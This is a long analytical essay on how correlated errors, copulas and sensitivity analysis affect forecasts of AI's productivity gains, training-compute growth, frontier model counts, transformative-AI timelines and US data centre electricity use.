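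Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model includes a related effect that builds up over time. Arnon projects that AI's contribution to annual TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then fade as firms run out of new tasks to automate. In the forecast, AI raises TFP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Growth remains permanently higher by a little under 0.04 points a year, because the sectors most exposed to AI were already improving faster than the rest and AI makes them a larger part of the economy.

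If TFP in exposed sectors grows one point a year faster than in other sectors, the exposed sectors' share of the economy has to rise by 4 points to produce that 0.04 (own arithmetic). A chain that multiplies today's averages would leave out this effect because it holds each sector's share fixed.

### Counting scenarios

In estimates by Misch and colleagues, the countries that stand to gain most also have the gains that are hardest to predict. The study combined 11 measures of exposure with four versions of the adoption rate to get 44 scenarios for each of 31 countries. The middle half of the scenarios runs from a gain of 0.8% to 2.95% in Luxembourg, and from about 0.3% to 0.7% in Romania. Luxembourg's range is also wider in proportion, with a top 3.7 times its bottom, compared with 2.3 times for Romania (own arithmetic).

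Each scenario is included because researchers had a measure available, and each counts equally however plausible it is, so the middle half of the scenarios is not a 50% interval. Five of the 11 exposure measures come from the same set of task ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues, so 20 of the 44 scenarios depend on those ratings. Another four come from only two underlying measures, each with a strict and a loose cut-off. Adding a third cut-off for either one would add four scenarios and move the quartiles without adding any evidence.

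Some of the low results come from how jobs are classified, not from AI. One measure of exposure compares the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks, and its strict version counts only occupations in the top quarter. Luxembourg's statistics sort workers into a few very broad occupational groups, almost none of which reach the cut-off. Exposure there is therefore close to zero in the four scenarios that use this version, which lowers the bottom of Luxembourg's range.

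The scenarios also leave out some important possibilities. All 44 start from the 23%, and none assumes a labour saving above 27%. The four that use Acemoglu's split between easy and hard tasks lower the saving to 7% for the hard ones. Misch and colleagues discuss a case outside the 44 in which specialist firms sell AI services to whole industries. Adoption would be about 80% in the US and 75% in Europe, and the gains would be about four times as large. Combining that case with each of the 11 exposure measures would have added 11 scenarios with far larger gains, making up a fifth of the new total.

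A grid like this also treats its inputs as independent. It pairs each exposure measure with each adoption rate exactly once, so an optimistic exposure estimate is no more likely to come with high adoption than with low. The 44 scenarios show how much the choice of inputs matters, but the share of them with gains above 2% isn't the probability that the gain will be above 2%.

### One number in three forecasts

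Shared error also affects comparisons between forecasts. The table sets out three that use Acemoglu's formula.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Misch and colleagues, preferred scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Eloundou ratings, strict reading | Eloundou ratings, broad reading | Eloundou ratings, a third version |
| Profitable share | 23% | 23% | 23%, cut to 18% for lower wages |
| Labour saving | 27% | about 25%, rising to 40% | 27% |
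| TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | 1.1% over five years |

All three forecasts find a modest gain, but they are not independent evidence for one because they share the 23% figure. That figure comes from a single study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. If the right figure is 11%, all three forecasts are about twice as high as they should be, and if it is 49%, they are less than half of what they should be.

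The variance formula shows how much the agreement is worth. For n equally good estimates whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Aghion and Bunel's ranges, the profitable share accounts for 46% of the variance of the log of the product. Two forecasts that share that factor and nothing else would therefore have errors with a correlation of 0.46. Three such forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones (own calculation). These three also share the task ratings, most of the evidence on labour savings and the formula itself, so the true figure is probably closer to one.

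The exposure figures differ because people interpret the same ratings differently, so comparing the resulting forecasts shows how much that interpretation matters. But a forecast that uses the 23% as an input can't confirm it.

### A simulation with independent draws

People who simulate a chain of estimates often draw every input independently without testing how that affects the result. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulates whether a language model would pay for itself in a security operations centre, the team that checks alerts about possible cyberattacks. For each piece of work, the simulation multiplies a security analyst's usual time by a *speed ratio*, the fraction of that time still needed with AI. The ratio averages 0.75, based on studies in which AI saved analysts 22 to 30% of their time. When the AI's answer is wrong, the analyst must redo the work.

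They ran 10,000 draws for each set-up at four levels of uncertainty, with the standard deviation of every uncertain input set to 5, 15, 25 or 35% of its mean. They reasonably used the same percentage for every input because they had no evidence for different ones.

The problem is that the simulation draws each speed ratio independently. It has three kinds of task, three grades of analyst and three levels of alert severity, which makes 27 combinations, each with its own ratio. All 27 ratios have the same average, because the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Some draws come out high and others low, so most of the uncertainty averages out.

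The size of this effect can be calculated from the alert volumes, times and wages that Casoria and colleagues published. Only 21 of the combinations involve work, and the largest accounts for 13% of labour costs. When each is weighted by its share of the cost, the average of the independent draws has 27% of the spread of a single draw. An input with a stated uncertainty of 25% therefore has an effective uncertainty of about 7%. The 90% interval for the overall speed ratio is 0.67–0.83 with independent draws and 0.38–0.98 with a single shared draw (own calculation).

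The right choice between these depends on the source of the uncertainty. Casoria and colleagues intend their percentages to cover both limited knowledge and day-to-day variation. Independent draws suit day-to-day variation, since one analyst's bad morning doesn't make another's much more likely. They don't suit limited knowledge, because if an AI assistant turns out to be slower than the trials suggested, it will probably be slower for most tasks and most analysts.

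The effect on the final answer is smaller than one might expect from the 27%, because accuracy contributes most of the uncertainty in the savings and the simulation already draws each model's accuracy only once. For the most accurate model that a centre can rent over the internet, using one speed ratio instead of 27 raises the standard deviation of the savings by nearly a quarter. At the lowest level of uncertainty, with start-up costs equal to 10% of normal labour costs, the chance that AI pays for itself falls from about 85% to about 80%. If accuracy and speed also had a correlation of 0.5, because a better model is more often right and quicker to use, the standard deviation would rise by about half (rough own calculations).

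Their main finding, that most set-ups lose money, therefore holds under this test. Its accuracy figures are a greater weakness, because they come from benchmarks of older models, many of which Casoria and colleagues acknowledge are obsolete.

### Putting correlation into a simulation

The best remedy is to model the common cause. Arnon does this without random draws. As AI improves in his projection, the labour saving rises from 25 to 40%, and the share of GDP that AI affects rises from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades. Each change alone would multiply the eventual gain by about 1.6, and together they multiply it by about 2.6 (own arithmetic). However, he projects only one path, which doesn't allow for faster or slower progress.

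A simulation can make the pace of progress random. In a spreadsheet, each row needs one random number for AI progress in general and one for each factor, all from a standard bell curve. The steps for a correlation of 0.5 are:

1. Give each factor a score of √0.5 × the common number + √0.5 × its own number.
2. Convert the score to a percentile of the bell curve, so that a score of 0 becomes the 50th percentile and 1.645 the 95th.
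3. Take the value at that percentile of the factor's own range.
4. Multiply the factors as before.

An analyst can make a factor depend more on progress in general by increasing the first √0.5 and reducing the second so that their squares still add up to 1. They might do this for the profitable share, which depends directly on the price of AI, and do the opposite for the labour share.

The steps above use a *copula*, a rule for how the percentiles of different quantities go together, whatever their individual distributions. Under the copula for independent factors, two factors both land in their top 5% in 0.25% of draws (0.05 × 0.05). With perfect correlation, both do so in 5% of draws. The bell-curve copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives about 1.2%.

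Ferson and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't determine the copula. Many patterns with the same correlation can differ a lot in how often the extremes coincide. In AI, exposure and the profitable share might be nearly unrelated while progress is ordinary, but both might jump to the top of their ranges if there is a breakthrough. The bell-curve copula would make it too rare for both to be that high at once. An analyst who takes a breakthrough seriously would do better to simulate it as a separate scenario with its own probability.

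An analyst who already has a list of simulated values for each factor can make the lists correlate by changing only the order of the values. Iman and Conover (1980) showed how to do this in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*. They were working on computer models of buried nuclear waste, where the properties of the rock also affect how soon groundwater reaches the waste. They published the method in a journal as *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (1982).

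The method starts with a second table that has one column per factor, each containing the whole numbers from 1 to the number of draws in random order. Matrix arithmetic then mixes the columns to give them the correlations the analyst wants. The analyst reorders each list to match its column, so that the list's largest value is in the same row as the column's largest number, the second largest value is with the second largest number, and so on. Each row of the reordered lists is then one draw with correlated factors.

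The method only reorders each factor's sampled values, so each factor keeps exactly the distribution it had. It works for any mix of distribution shapes because it uses *rank correlation*, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. It was also accurate in the nuclear waste example, where, with 15 inputs and 100 draws, the correlations for the 105 pairs missed their targets by at most 0.036. Iman and Conover note that the method is useful even when the inputs should be independent, because it removes most of the accidental correlation in a random sample.

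They also warn that sampling dependent inputs as if they were independent can make the output invalid, because averages that should be unbiased may be biased. The table for Aghion and Bunel's chain gives a small example, in which the mean rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

### When nobody knows the correlation

An analyst who can't defend any particular correlation can still calculate the limits of what is possible. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out these limits for two shares or probabilities in 1935. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%. If the events are independent, both happen 6.4% of the time. If the less likely event happens only when the other does, both happen 22% of the time, and if the events exclude each other, they never happen together.

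The same limits apply to an economy. If AI could do 29% of all work, and 22% of all work takes place in firms that use AI, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 22% of all work. Multiplying by a share of exposed work is a different calculation, because that share already accounts for the overlap.

Perfect correlation gives a product of positive factors its largest possible standard deviation, and analysts can calculate this case easily by using the same random number for every factor. But Ferson and colleagues point out that perfect correlation doesn't give the limit for a particular percentile.

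Aghion and Bunel's chain shows how this can happen. Under perfect correlation, all three factors are in their top 5% in the same 5% of draws. The products of those draws range from 1.07 to 1.24, so the 95th percentile is 1.07. Rearranging the values within that group only, so that the highest exposure goes with slightly lower values of the other two factors, can bring every product in the group to about 1.15 and so raise the 95th percentile to 1.15. No other arrangement can raise it further. By the same reasoning, the 5th percentile can be as low as 0.07 (own calculation).

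So the 90% interval can't extend below 0.07 or above 1.15, however the errors depend on each other. Partial knowledge of that dependence doesn't narrow such limits by much. In Ferson and colleagues' examples, knowing that two quantities have exactly zero correlation removes almost none of the uncertainty, especially in the tails, because zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence.

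*Probability bounds analysis* also drops the assumption that the analyst knows each factor's distribution. It replaces the single curve for a factor with two curves that bound where the true one could lie, and carries both through the calculation. If the analyst knows only a factor's lowest and highest possible values, the two curves are as far apart as those values allow. The factor's correlation with the others then usually doesn't matter, because the limits on the result are the same whatever the correlation is.

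Applying this to Aghion and Bunel's chain, using only the ends of their ranges, gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, the all-extremes range they published. They were right to publish it if they were unwilling to assume anything about the values in between or how the factors vary together. The range contains no probabilities, but it can still settle some questions. For example, if their inputs and formula are right, AI could not add 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth, however the factors are correlated.

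## Projecting compute: growth rates and bottlenecks

A projection of computing power multiplies by the same growth rate once for every year it covers. The yearly factors are therefore perfectly correlated, so a rate that is too high in the first year is too high in every year, and the errors don't cancel. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Over five years, fourfold annual growth raises compute 1,024-fold and fivefold growth raises it 3,125-fold, so a 25% difference in the rate triples the answer.

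### Steady errors and yearly surprises

Suppose the log error in the growth rate is 0.2 a year, roughly the gap between fourfold and fivefold annual growth (ln 1.25 is 0.22). Its effect on the projection depends on the form the error takes.

If the true growth rate is constant but unknown, the same error recurs every year. The log error after t years is 0.2 × t, which reaches 1.0 after five years, a factor of about 2.7. If the analyst instead knows the average rate but growth varies independently from year to year, high and low years partly cancel. The log error is then 0.2 × √t, or 0.45 after five years, a factor of about 1.6.

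| Years ahead | Constant but unknown rate | Independent yearly surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

These factors are one standard deviation in either direction. After five years, the 90% interval extends by a factor of 5.2 either way if the uncertainty comes from an unknown constant rate, and 2.1 if it comes from yearly surprises (our calculation).

In a simulation, drawing the growth rate once per simulated future makes its error persist across years, while drawing a new rate every year makes the errors independent. Drawing a new rate every year is an easy mistake, and it makes a ten-year projection look far more certain than it is. Real growth rates have both kinds of error, and the squares of the two log errors add.

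A long record pins down the past average growth rate but doesn't show that the rate will last. Construction time is one reason it might not. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical, and that Meta's Hyperion cluster, which needs more than 1.5 GW, will take four or five years. If larger clusters keep taking longer to build, growth will slow, and a range centred on the historical rate will be centred too high.

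### The smallest of several limits

Compute can't keep growing on trend beyond what the world can supply. A training run needs electricity, chips and data, so the lowest of several uncertain limits determines the largest feasible run. An analyst can easily combine these limits incorrectly, even after estimating each one well.

The smallest limit can't exceed any of the others, so its median is no higher than the lowest of the individual medians, and usually lower. If two independent limits each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a given size, the chance that both allow it is 25%. With four such limits the chance is 6%, and the median of the smallest limit is at about the 16th percentile of any one of them (own arithmetic).

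Positive correlation between the limits raises the median of the smallest one, because when limits tend to be high together, a single low limit is less likely to be the constraint. With perfect correlation, the median of the smallest limit equals the lowest of the individual medians. In a product, positive correlation instead widens the range and leaves the median unchanged.

Alternatives have the opposite effect. If a developer could train either at one huge site or across many smaller ones, the compute limit is the larger of the two options' limits, and its median is at least as high as the higher of their medians.

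### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) applied this reasoning to the largest training run feasible by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. The study estimated four limits, each with an 80% range.

| Limit | What sets it | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
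| Power | US data centre capacity left over for AI, and one company's share of it | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | growth in the packaging of AI chips and the supply of their memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | the stock of text, images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | the minimum time chips need to exchange results, batch after batch | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power limit is a small chain with a subtraction in the middle. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach roughly 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Data centres doing other work had about 37 GW and would reach 60 GW at 8% growth. The remaining 30 GW would be available for AI. The company with the most AI chips, probably Google, might have 33% of that, and it might put 80% of its share into one run:

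(90 − 60) × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

The 80% share for training comes from assuming that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute then grows fourfold, training uses four units of compute for every unit used for serving, or 80% of the total.

Subtracting non-AI capacity from a projected total magnifies the effect of errors in the growth rate. Epoch AI considered annual growth of 10 to 30% in total capacity achievable. Over six years, those rates lead to 71 and 193 GW, which differ by a factor of 2.7. Subtracting the capacity for other work leaves 12 and 134 GW for AI, which differ by a factor of 11 (own arithmetic).

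Uncertainty about the data limit grows for a different reason. The study assumed that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's 2022 finding that a model should have one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data. Training compute is about six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters, so under this rule it grows with the square of the amount of data. The study estimated the stock at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a fiftyfold range that becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute before any other uncertainty is counted.

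Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible, with power as the tightest limit and chips the next. That figure is the midpoint of the power range on a log scale. If each range is lognormal and the four limits are independent, the lowest limit has a median of about 10^29 FLOP, and there is about a one-third chance that all four allow a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If the limits are perfectly correlated, the chance rises to half (own calculation).

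The word "likely" therefore depends on the ranges being cautious. Epoch AI called them conservative because it assumed that nobody would expand the power supply faster than utilities and outside analysts were forecasting. It also argued that a developer could afford new power stations, since by 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Someone who expects companies to pay for new power stations has reason to raise the power range, unless they also expect ten-year waits for transmission lines.

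The study modeled correlations between its inputs explicitly, which is rare. It simulated the inputs with a Gaussian copula and published a table of the correlations and the reason for each. For example, growth in power capacity and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5, because heavy investment in chips would probably bring investment in power. But two of the signs appear to be reversed. The table gives training time a correlation of +0.5 with both growth rates, on the grounds that developers would train for longer if either power or chips were scarce. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, which would narrow the ranges for power and chips because longer runs would partly make up for scarcity of either.

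### The 2025 projection

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines what happens if current trends continue, whereas the 2024 study examined what was feasible. It projects that by 2030 the largest training runs will use about 10^29 FLOP and need about 10 GW of power, in clusters costing around $200 billion. It finds that limits on data, chips, power and other inputs need not stop the trend before then. Epoch AI considers investment the main uncertainty.

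The projection describes 10^29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or about five years of fourfold annual growth. At fivefold annual growth, the top of the report's range, the multiple would be about 3,000.

The extra power comes mostly from an assumption about time. In 2024, Epoch AI worked out what an on-trend run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Chips would be 4 times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would save another factor of 2, and runs would last 3 times as long:

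5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 GW

By 2025 Epoch AI thought training runs might have stopped getting longer. Without the factor of 3 for longer runs, the same run would need about 17 GW, and a run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 8 GW (own arithmetic). The second estimate is close to the new figure of 10 GW.

Based on the 2025 figures, the supply of AI computing power could also limit the trend. Epoch AI estimates that one frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it lasts, and that the installed total grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs stay the same length and the compute per run grows fourfold a year, one run will need 40% of the total after five years. At fivefold growth, the top of the range, it will need 121% (own arithmetic), so that rate can't last until 2030 unless chip production speeds up or runs get longer.

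### How the inputs have fared

The trend has held up fairly well. Epoch AI calculated that fourfold growth would take the top models past 10^26 FLOP during 2024, and the first model in its database to pass that level, xAI's Grok 3, appeared in February 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of findings that goes up to November 2026, allows a check on the chip limit. The 2024 study assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster, which together imply that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, within that range. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year (own arithmetic). That is slower than the fourfold trend, so developers who want to stay on it will have to train for longer or spread runs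 over several sites.

Two errors in the power chain roughly offset each other. The 80% share for a single run looks high, because Epoch AI later found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. The 30 GW left over for AI looks low, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a central estimate of about 50 GW in the US by 2030. Replacing both numbers gives 50 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 5.4 GW, compared with the original 8 GW (own arithmetic).

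The 33% depends on which company is doing the training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a run by any one of them would have had much less compute available than a run by Google.

### How many models will pass a threshold

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their simulation works like this:

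1. The total compute used for AI grows by about 4.1 times a year.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of each year takes somewhere between 5 and 50% of that training compute.
4. Models of other sizes share the compute in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large receive about ten times as much in total.
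5. The program draws random models of each size until the compute runs out, then counts those above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
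| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The 4.1-fold annual growth rate is a weighted average of two figures. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario had total AI compute growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight. Compounded over the five years from 2023 to 2028, the two rates give totals that differ by a factor of 22 (own arithmetic).

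The simulation starts from a growth rate of 4.1, a weighted average of the historical rate of 6.3, which gets a quarter of the weight, and a rate of 3.4. To represent the uncertainty, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above 4.1, the simulation almost never uses the historical rate. Drawing 6.3 in a quarter of the runs and 3.4 in the rest would have kept the disagreement between the two rates in the result.

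Uncertainty about compute growth affects this forecast less than one would expect. Each tenfold band of model sizes gets about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contains about the same number of models. Making the largest model ten times larger therefore adds only one more band above the threshold, and the count depends on the logarithm of compute. When Kumar and Manning raised the weight on the historical growth rate from 10% to 50%, total compute in 2028 rose almost fourfold (own arithmetic), but the median number of models above 10^26 FLOP rose only from 64 to 101.

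The number of models in each band depends heavily on the share of compute going to the largest model. In the worked example, raising that share from 5% to 50% cuts the number from about 56 to about 5. Recent data don't narrow the share much, since it has ranged from about 10% to 46%. Drawing it from a uniform distribution instead of a lognormal one lowers the median for 10^26 from 81 to 68.

The share of compute used for training is fixed in each run, so the interval doesn't include any uncertainty about it. Using the 70 to 90% share from Epoch AI's GATE model raises the median to 105, with an interval of 59 to 183. Kumar and Manning report exactly the same figures for a separate test that gives smaller models more of the compute, so one set must be a mistake. The figures probably belong to the training share, because the number of models for 2024 is twice that in the main forecast, which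 is about what more than doubling the training compute would produce.

Their intervals captured every observed count from 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they chose the parameters using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested.

### Scenarios and intervals

Epoch AI made its own forecast a month later, and readers can adjust it in an online tool. The forecast has six inputs, three of which vary across scenarios.

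| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, models near the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario also has an 80% interval, which covers only the three inputs that stay the same across scenarios: what hardware costs for a given speed, how long training runs last, and how compute is spread across models. It leaves out investment and the number of models, so it doesn't mean the same thing as the intervals from Kumar and Manning.

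The gap between scenarios includes differences in investment and the number of models, but the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The range comes from setting all three varying inputs to their extremes. Epoch AI concedes that low investment and a high concentration of compute don't necessarily go together, and chose the combination because it gives the lowest counts. So neither the range of 61 to 528 nor the band around any one line on the chart is an 80% interval.

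For the start of 2027, the scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold spread, while Kumar and Manning's 90% interval is 12 to 38. For the start of 2028, the median scenario gives 80, near the top of their range of 27 to 81. Both forecasts use the same database, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

Both also leave out models missing from the database, which includes only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Epoch AI found that at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Coverage is much better near the frontier, so the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP will get worse as that much training compute becomes common.

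Models listed as above 10^25 FLOP may be below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates the compute behind some of them from their benchmark scores, because the developers haven't published it. One has an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall below the threshold if the true figure were 10% lower.

Epoch AI checked its forecast in two ways that other forecasters should copy. It tested the method on held-out years, and its predictions of the number of new models were off by an average of 5 after two years and 8.5 after five. (The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it didn't check the investment figures.) Epoch also added up the electricity all the projected training runs would need. The totals for 2030 were unreasonably high, so it lowered investment in the largest run by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by about half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion.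 Even after that cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training, while estimates of total AI power demand in 2030 centre on 100 GW.

### The Direct Approach

Uncertain growth rates add the most error when the output is a date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach*, an interactive model from 2023, estimates when AI will become transformative, meaning it changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

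The Direct Approach first estimates how much training compute an AI would need to do science. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the idea as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. The more compute an AI was trained with, the more text the judge needs. If the judge would need more than a whole paper, the Direct Approach treats the AI as good enough to do science. It then projects when developers will be able to afford that much compute, based on growth in spending, cheaper hardware and *algorithmic progress*, which reduces the compute needed for a given result.

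In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of the growth inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
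| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the forecasters. Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

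The time to reach a target is the logarithm of the remaining gap divided by the growth rate, so a different growth rate can move the date by decades. Higher spending and better algorithms together give about a 4.3-fold improvement a year at the middle of the default ranges, and about 1.5-fold with the superforecasters' numbers. Ignoring cheaper hardware, a million-fold gap would close in about 9 years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one (own arithmetic).

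The forecasters' inputs have proved inaccurate. The forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One team had written that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and another that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. By 2025, Epoch AI had found that the cost of training frontier models was growing 2.5-fold (150%) a year, well above even its own defaults.

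The tournament asked about spending as far ahead as 2050, so a few years of rapid growth could still be part of a low average. But spending would then have to level off almost at once. At 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, $35 million grows to only about $530 million by 2050 (own arithmetic), and frontier training runs already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Both groups of forecasters gave estimates below that range, partly because the tournament asked about the efficiency of training image classifiers, which Hadshar used as a stand-in for progress on language models.

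Better data on spending and algorithms can't settle the date, because other inputs are matters of judgement. One is how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge. The default range is about 7 to 433 times as much. When Convergence Analysis narrowed this to 5 to 100 times, the median moved from 2033, the default result at the time, to 2039. Assuming that people need only 2 to 5 times as much text moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI to fool the judge for ten times as much text gave 2057.

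The result is sensitive even to the scaling law, which looks like the firmest part of the model. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers refitted the Chinchilla scaling law to data reconstructed from a published graph and got different parameters. When Convergence Analysis put these parameters into a notebook version of the model, which uses different assumptions, the compute needed fell by a factor of 100 and the median year moved from 2054 to 2044.

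The tournament participants thought transformative AI was much less likely than the model implied when it used their own inputs. The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' numbers and 65% with the experts'. Hadshar and colleagues compared this with a survey that had asked the participants directly, defining transformative AI as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. The median answers were 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts. The participants mostly doubted the model, or doubted that an AI that can write convincing papers would make the economy grow that fast.

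## Finding which factor drives the range: electricity for US data centres

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input adds to the width of a range. It suits forecasts of data centre electricity use because the inputs are concrete and the forecasters disagree a lot.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centres will use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, or 11.8% of the national total, up from 192 TWh in 2024. The researchers also reran their model with different assumptions to show how much each one affects the estimate.

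### The chain

The model counts the equipment in data centres and multiplies by the power it draws. For each type of server, the calculation is

installed servers × average power × 8,760 hours a year

The model then adds storage and networking equipment and multiplies the total by the *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.36 means cooling and other overhead add 36%.

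The number of installed servers depends on how many are shipped and how long they last. If AI servers last five years, those running in 2030 are the ones manufacturers shipped from 2026 to 2030. The shipment forecasts come from IDC, a market research firm.

Average power depends on how hard the servers work:

average power = busy power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its *rated power*, the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. They expect servers that train models to run at 80% utilization and servers that answer users' requests (*inference*) to run at 20% in 2030. Utilization is so low for inference because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours.

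Suppose a server rated at 10 kilowatts draws 7 when busy and 2 when idle. If it is used for inference and is busy 20% of the time, it averages 7 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3 kilowatts, more than half of which is idle draw.

AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh. With nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, each averages about 2.1 kilowatts. Other servers, storage and networking bring the equipment total to about 477 TWh, and multiplying by 1.36 gives 649 (own arithmetic).

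The PUE figures are hard to reconcile. For 2030, Smith and colleagues put the PUE of facilities serving AI equipment at 1.136 and the national average at 1.36. AI servers use about three-quarters of the equipment's electricity, so both figures can be right only if the facilities serving everything else have a PUE of about 2, but the national average was already 1.55 in 2018. Perhaps many AI servers are in less efficient buildings. If AI servers ran at 1.136 and the rest at 1.55, the total would be about 590 TWh (own arithmetic).

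### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest sensitivity test changes one assumption, leaves the others alone and records the new result. Smith and colleagues ran four such scenarios.

| Change | Reason for testing it | TWh in 2030 | Change from 649 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | forecasts keep falling, and some chips may go abroad | 578 | −71 |
| 15% more custom chips | another research firm forecasts many more | 664 | +15 |
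| AI chips last 4 years, not 5 | reports of early failures | 590 | −59 |
| Idle power and inference utilization both 30%, not 20% | comments from industry experts | 782 | +133 |

The custom chips are ones that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use, unlike the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to other companies.

The total is most sensitive to the number of chips. A 15% cut in chips lowers the total by 11%, or about 0.7% for each 1% change, while cutting the lifetime by a fifth lowers it by 9%, or about 0.45% for each 1%. The inference scenario has by far the largest effect, a 20% increase (own arithmetic), because Smith and colleagues changed its inputs by more, raising two of them by half.

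### The stress test

They also combined the changes into an all-extremes range of 521 to 843 TWh, which they call "Compounded Uncertainty". They describe it as a "stress test" and think it unlikely that all the inputs would go to their extremes together.

If the changes are independent, an alternative is to add their squares and take the square root. The two decreases then combine to √(71² + 59²), or 92 TWh, and the two increases to √(15² + 133²), or 134 TWh. This gives a range of about 557 to 783 TWh (own arithmetic).

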